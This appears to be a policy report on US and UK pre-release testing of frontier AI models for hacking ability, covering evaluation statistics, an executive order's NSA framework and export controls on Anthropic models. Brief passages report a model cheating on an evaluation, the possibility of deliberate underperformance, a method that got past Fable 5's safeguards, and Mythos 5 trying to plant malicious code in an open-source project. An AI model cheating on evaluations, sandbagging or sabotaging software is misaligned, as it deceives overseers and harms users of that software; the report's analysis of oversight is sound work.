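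Low success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one working attack (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Evaluators who make only 30 attempts have about a 55% chance of seeing no successes (0.98³⁰).

Repeated long attempts are not expensive. UK AISI put the cost of one full-length attempt on a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 or $4,600.

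Real attempts are rarely independent, however. If a model lacks knowledge that the task requires, its hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first, and the 87% is far too high. If the attacker learns from each failure and changes the instructions, the figure may be too low. Failed attacks on a real company can also alert its security staff, a risk that the published ranges leave out.

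Short testing windows make these problems worse. A team with less than a week, as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to choose between running more attempts, improving its prompts and reading transcripts for signs that the model cheated. The institute warns that faster release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time to check their results properly. Cheating has already significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. The Kimi K3 report came out within a week of launch, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

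### Successes and failures as evidence

Once evaluators have checked for cheating, a success proves that a model can do the task under the test's conditions. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones three times, which shows that it can attack an undefended network from inside, even if later attempts fail. These results don't show that a criminal could do the same to a bank with a good security team, or how much damage a general release would cause. But they gave officials a good reason to warn companies with weak defences, and UK AISI published its results with advice on basic security.

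A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence than a success. It shows that the model lacks an ability only if the evaluators made enough attempts, got the model's best performance and tested the version that people will use, and if the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

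Some failures are still informative. Taken alone, Kimi K3's 41 failures to gain full control would be consistent with a success rate of up to 7% on similar flaws. But the strongest models succeeded about half the time on the same test, so it could clearly detect the skill, and officials could reasonably conclude that Kimi K3 was well behind those models that July. They would have been wrong to conclude that Kimi K3, or its next version, could never gain full control. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but only about a month later the newer checkpoint completed that range in three of ten attempts.

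## How does the American early-access framework work?

CAISI tests models under agreements with each developer. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate arrangement that gives the central decision to the NSA. The administration has not published the resulting framework, so outsiders know it mainly through the order's text and press reports.

### The text of section 3

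Section 3 of the order, which covers early access, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a secret test of how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials at the Pentagon. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside section 3, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

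The sentence that gives the director this power is ambiguous. It follows a clause about setting the threshold and begins "Such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, ruling on each model, or both. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes it to mean ruling on models, with several agencies setting the threshold together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

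A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect its secrets and limit what officials may do with the model. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still be within the order's terms. The developer and the government also together select trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such infrastructure.

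Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can't refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model, and that they can neither see nor contest the benchmark. By its terms, the order also creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. But the NSA has to run a model to test it, so it would probably need the developer's help to label one before release.

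Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that section 3 rules out licensing but creates what a licensing scheme would most need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

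### When the 30 days start

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before general release. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, for example, says the government gets exclusive access for 30 days before models become public.

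Suppose a developer plans to release an imaginary model, Heron, to the public on 30 April 2027, and to give trusted partners a month with it beforehand. If the government gets the full 30 days, the calendar looks like this:

| Date | What the order provides for | If the 30 days ran before general release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer asks whether Heron will count as covered | The same |
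| 1 March | The government gets Heron | Nobody outside the company has Heron |
| 31 March | Trusted partners get Heron | The government gets Heron, and partners may get it the same day |
| 30 April | General release | General release |

Under the order, the government gets Heron 60 days before the public and 30 days before the hospitals and banks. This gives officials more time to find dangerous flaws, but the hospitals and banks wait a month longer for a tool that would help them fix their own systems. If a developer released a model to the public without giving it to partners first, it is unclear from the order when the 30 days would begin. The sensible reading would be 30 days before launch.

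If the framework had existed in the spring, a full window for Mythos would have opened on 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations. Those 30 days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as the minimum for even black-box testing. If a developer offered much less, the evaluators would again have too little time.

### From the abandoned draft to the signed order

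On 6 May, Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which new models would come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so his remark sounded like a proposal for licensing. Susie Wiles reportedly played down the remark inside the administration, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal*.

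Senior officials fell into three camps, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. David Sacks wanted few constraints on industry. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Wiles and Scott Bessent favoured something close to the final order, in which companies would voluntarily let the government see their models first. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The Portland Medium reported that some of the companies wanted a review period of only about 14 days.

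The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks argued that voluntary reviews could become compulsory and hand China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

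The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which was a real burden on developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the order, cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. With windows that long, testers could have had all six in the queue at once.

Testing would have been voluntary under the abandoned draft. The leaked text, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, provides for a "voluntary framework" and contains the same disclaimer about licensing, word for word. Several sources also told CyberScoop (2026) on the day of the cancellation that the regime would be voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly describes the draft as requiring a 90-day review and giving the government formal evaluation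 powers.

A still earlier version may have been stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an early, unsigned draft that was mandatory, and Tech Policy Press says that officials rewrote the draft to forbid mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a supporting statute, and the order doesn't invoke one.

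Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal, and Trump signed it in private twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The only substantive change in section 3 was the cut in the window from 90 days to 30. The longer window would have opened for Heron on 31 December, 120 days before general release.

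### What is known about the framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Forlini describes the document at that meeting as a draft, so officials may have changed it afterwards. Three sources told Axios that the White House would show the details only to companies taking part (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

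A few of the framework's terms are public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen an earlier draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, in which a developer compares two versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed. This could matter a good deal to a developer that tests many versions of a model in a month, since reviewing each one separately would be unworkable. But an exemption for experiments also needs a limit, or a company could release an unreviewed model to many users and call it a test. Outsiders don't know whether the framework sets such a limit.

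The framework doesn't cover open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers this on the same day that Cairncross said at the Black Hat security conference that he wanted the whole planet to adopt American open-source AI. Excluding these models leaves a serious gap if an American developer releases the weights of one with Mythos's abilities, but it also spares small developers a review they may not have the staff for.

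The administration has not said which companies have joined the framework. Six companies signed a separate White House accord on 29 September, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Early access alone doesn't show that a company has joined the framework, because companies were already giving the government early access before it was ready. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had done so with its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

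The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland in August that "we want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He spoke of many conversations with frontier companies but didn't name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. His remark doesn't show that the programme was running. He may have meant access for staff use rather than testing, because another directive in June required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

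The NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency uses the model to test the defences of American military networks and assesses how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The order's conditions for early access include limits on "use", so the unpublished framework should settle whether the NSA may use an unreleased model against a foreign network during the 30 days.

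Little has come out since then. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. The White House appears not to have published the framework by early December.

CAISI's findings may also have become harder to see. In the *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026), dated 26 June, the senator asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. Any such ban was not total, since CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, but both of those models are Chinese.

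### Who checks the NSA, and who chooses the partners

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside who could catch a mistake. IAPS reads the order as having the Treasury and CISA share in setting the threshold, which would provide some check within the government, though neither reading provides one outside it.

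CAISI's published work shows why outside checks are useful. Outsiders can question the change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score because both figures are public, and other evaluators can learn from the gaps CAISI found in its own rules on cheating. The NSA's benchmark could easily have similar faults. A dangerous model could escape review if those faults made it look weak, and developers would face unnecessary delays if the faults made their models look strong. Evaluators at other institutes and companies are best placed to spot such errors, but they would not know to look for them.

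Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields the government publishes its criteria, takes public comment and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

The lack of criteria for trusted partners worries people with very different politics. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Neither offers evidence that officials have done this, and the order says they are supposed to choose partners together with the developer. But a developer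 that depends on the government's goodwill may not argue much about the list. Frazier and Rozenshtein also warn that a company that officials leave out, for good reasons or bad, may be less prepared when attackers get the same abilities, though they still thought the scheme worth the risk.

Secret rules can also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up training its first frontier model can't plan a launch around rules it hasn't seen, while three of its biggest competitors commented on a draft.

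The Federation of American Scientists proposes two remedies. First, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors of the standards. These non-profits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for the government. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

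The second proposal is easy to support. Criteria of that kind might, for instance, make any electricity supplier above a certain size eligible, leaving officials less room to reward friends. The plan for assessors is weaker than it looks. These centres are independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, is a major customer of several of them. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main source of work that a benchmark is poor. The federation accepts that another layer of review takes time. Assessors could avoid most of the delay by examining the benchmark before a model arrives, just as UK AISI prepares its tests in advance.

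### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to comment to Axios on its decision to keep the framework private. The strongest arguments for secrecy apply to the benchmark. Developers who knew the tasks could train a model to do just badly enough on them to stay below the threshold. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult, and perhaps which software flaws it knows about.

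Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to join a voluntary scheme. A company will hesitate to show officials an unfinished model if competitors might learn its abilities or launch date. The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, because a powerful hacking model would be easier to steal from a small utility than from Anthropic. Officials can also revise private rules in a week when a new model makes them obsolete, which would be hard if each change required public consultation.

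None of this requires the whole framework to be secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. The White House could publish how a company joins, how long a review lasts, what the NSA may do with a model during it and how a developer can object to the result, without revealing any test questions. The need for speed is a better argument against long consultations than against publication, since officials could post a revised version the day they adopt it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

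Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a compromise based on the export rules for computer hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed so that companies can tell which products need attention. Officials would keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simple screen, such as an amount of training computation or a score on an open test, and update it as models improve. The screen would be crude, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in hacking ability. But a developer would know months ahead whether to expect a review, and outsiders could notice if a model that obviously met the screen's criteria went on sale without a review.

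## Is early access voluntary in practice?

Under the order of 2 June, developers may decline to take part in early access. By the end of that month, however, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off two new models and the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back one. Whether early access is voluntary in practice depends largely on whether these companies could have refused.

### The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 order

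Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

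The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that officials had given no earlier sign that they considered Fable a national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By midnight the company had turned off both models for every customer, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

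The two sides give different reasons for the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company says every other model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones.

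If that is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. But on 12 June officials had a warning from the head of a major cloud company and no such comparison to set against it. Anthropic itself had also spent more than two months telling them how dangerous models of this class could be.

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would get it. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted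 the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for about 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained another filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It had also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company said it would have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators, provide computing power for government research, and tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses.

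The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic describes its list of commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell how much of it officials demanded. Still, a company whose best products are off the market is in a poor position to bargain, so it is hard to call the early access that Anthropic has promised since June simply voluntary.

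### What government testers had seen

Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable's public launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. It says nobody found a universal jailbreak, but it doesn't break down the hours or name the US agencies involved.

The testers apparently either had not found Amazon's method or had not thought it important. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says Amazon's method got past them only for requests of that sort. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the directive, have tested the safeguards from before and after the change and consider both extraordinarily strong.

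If so, the Commerce Department withdrew a product over a weakness that its own specialists would have considered small. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a method by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily people can find it. An agreed scale could have helped a lot on 12 June. But the companies drafting it all have an interest in keeping models on sale, so officials would need staff who could score methods themselves.

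### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. It spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the government, and Sam Altman discussed the model at the White House in early June. The company expected it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier, spoke to Altman on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had "tested and approved"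 the model. The source denied that the administration was becoming stricter in general, and said that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In a memo that The Information obtained, Altman told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and officials gave feedback. That feedback could mean anything from advice to a veto, but a company would be unlikely to add a customer whom officials had just advised against.

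OpenAI went along with the arrangement but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It had accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", expecting cooperation to get the model to the public sooner than refusal would.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

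The White House statement is correct about the law, since nobody has identified a rule that would have stopped OpenAI from launching in June. It is less convincing as a description of what happened, because OpenAI had said publicly that it was holding the model back at the government's request, and it released the model to everyone only after the government had tested it.

### The releases of autumn 2026

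By autumn the unpublished framework was in place. Before the August White House meeting, Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. Fortune (2026) reported that attending companies had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology wrote a few days later that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI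 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra attributes these precautions to the company's own policy and doesn't mention a government request. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had told its customers that it was acting on a government request.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users and let organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply to it for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic was by then publicly running admissions itself, whereas in late June the government had determined which organisations could have Mythos 5 in an annex to a letter.

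These launches suggest that developers regained control of their releases, but the launches would look much the same if officials had quietly reviewed the models first and raised no objection. A company that has learned what officials want may also restrict a model before anyone asks. The limited first stage of Astra's release closely resembles what the White House had requested for GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had its own good reasons to be careful with a model that could break into well-protected systems.

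### How an export control can take a model away from everyone

Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreign countries and people. The Commerce Department's main authority for items with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

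According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter to Anthropic was of this type and relied on a section of the Act about interim controls on emerging technologies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to its clients, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

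Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so the rules apply even if nothing leaves the country. For example, programmers at a bank in Ohio might use a tool that sends their work to Fable. If one of them is a French citizen, each of her requests could be an unlicensed export, but Anthropic would see only requests from the bank. Greenberg Traurig warns that the same problem arises when a company has built a model into its internal software or when an AI agent calls the model without anyone logging in.

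The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to turn off the models for Americans too. The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by covering the listed organisations and their foreign employees. That solution works for a hundred institutions but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

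Lawyers disagree about whether the law reaches this far. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that access to a model is a legal "release" of technology, because a user who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. Each answer may be a release, but the letter controlled the models themselves and did not identify any forbidden answers. The essay adds that, according to the department's own export bureau, potential access alone doesn't count as a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

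The R Street Institute objects on practical grounds that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track a machine by its serial number but can't track software this way. This argument is strong for open-weight models but weaker for Fable, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the company closed it within hours.

There is also a reasonable case for acting first, which the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe a weakness could give foreign attackers dangerous abilities, it is safer to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, because nobody can take back what an attacker has learned. On 12 June, this reasoning would have justified a pause of a few days. It doesn't explain why Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks if many other models on sale could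 do the same things.

A developer that disagrees with the order has few quick remedies. It can apply for a licence, try to persuade the department or sue. But the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. That leaves narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. A developer that ignored the order in the meantime would risk civil and criminal penalties.

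Anthropic obeyed the order, criticised it openly and negotiated. It had already filed to go public, so a long dispute would have been especially expensive. The controls also ended within 18 days, probably sooner than a court would have reached a final decision, so courts may never properly test a power that works this quickly.

### Is this licensing?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, likewise argues that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" regime that repurposes old legal powers. All three object that officials can decide who may sell a model without publishing criteria or hearing appeals, which would let them favour some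 companies over others.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were subject to something close to literal licensing. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreigner, which in practice meant that nobody could have them. The later letter listed the organisations that could receive Mythos 5 without a licence.

The argument against calling early access a licensing system starts with the order itself, which disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. More importantly, Anthropic didn't need permission to launch Fable on 9 June, whereas a drug company breaks the law if it sells an unapproved drug. Officials stepped in only after a specific report of a problem, and they reversed themselves in less than three weeks, faster than most licensing offices process an application. OpenAI called its own limited release voluntary, and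 two months after that release it began launching a model with stronger hacking abilities without announcing any government restriction.

These points show that the United States has no general licensing system for AI models, but not that companies are free to refuse early access. The disclaimer doesn't cover export controls, so officials can still use a different law to penalize a company that displeases them. The quick reversal is a reassuring sign that the government is willing to change its mind, but it followed concessions from Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the speed itself, because companies and investors can't plan around controls that are imposed and lifted within a month.

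The government in effect has a veto that it can use at any time but seldom does. If officials say nothing, a company can go ahead, whereas under licensing it would have to wait. A veto is a much lighter burden for most developers, but it can also be less fair, because a licensing office has to apply some rule to everyone, while officials with a veto can stop one company after ignoring many others.

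### Facts that would settle the question

Whether early access is voluntary depends on what happens to companies that refuse. Outsiders can partly judge this from signs such as whether a launch waits for officials, who chooses the first customers, whether the company wanted the limits on its release, and what consequences it would face for refusing.

| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra and the 5.2 models |
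|---|---|---|---|
| **Did release wait for officials?** | Not at first; their return did | Apparently, though the White House denies it | Not publicly known |
| **Who chose the early customers?** | Anthropic at launch; the government on 26 June | OpenAI proposed them and officials approved them | OpenAI and Anthropic, as far as is known |
| **Did the developer want the limits?** | No | No | The companies present them as their own |
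| **What would refusal have cost?** | Civil or criminal penalties | Unknown, but Anthropic had just lost two models | Unknown |

By these signs, the government compelled Anthropic in June. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it agreed two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best products. That can reasonably be called pressure, even if no official threatened the company. OpenAI may also have agreed partly because it shared the government's worries, and its post about GPT-5.6 gives the company's own safety reasons for releasing the model in phases. The evidence about autumn fits the White House's view better, but it is thin because the framework is secret and no company has openly tested it.

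The government can also punish a company in ways unrelated to releases. According to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive does not address testing, but a developer with large federal contracts will notice that officials are willing to withdraw business over a disagreement.

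Companies may join for reasons other than fear. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers gain from a partnership with the White House because it lends them official legitimacy and helps keep out smaller competitors. If so, wide participation would be weak evidence either way about whether the framework is voluntary, since companies that benefit would join whether or not they could refuse.

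A refusal would be much better evidence of whether early access is voluntary. In Britain, Anthropic reportedly declined in September to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, with no known penalty. If an American developer refused to share a powerful new model with the NSA, launched it on the planned date and kept its contracts and foreign customers, the White House would have good evidence that companies decide for themselves. If the developer received an export-control letter the same week, officials would struggle to persuade the next one that participation was optional.

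## Which governments get access, and in what order?

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A foreign government that wants early access to an American model may therefore need the US government's cooperation as well as the developer's.

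### The request and its reversal

The request came from the national cyber director's office, which had also helped ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

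If that was the policy, it hadn't kept British testers out before. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch in June and GPT-6 Astra in the week OpenAI released it. American agencies may have seen those two models first. But the institute still had no access to Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks after its release on 1 September. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that officials were worried.

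The White House request is the most likely reason for the change. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more "domestic and international partners" access. Another possible reason is an incident during a British test in July. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, and that Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations. Ticong also notes that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted that model to American organisations.

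The White House soon restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the newspaper credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Trump's representatives and the companies did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the report.

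Journalists disagree about what the White House reversed. Stan describes a request to wait until American agencies had finished, whereas The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, describes a request not to share models before release at all. The first request would let Britain test models only after the United States, and the second would end British pre-release testing. The unpublished American framework might settle which rule applies now, but two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions the framework leaves open.

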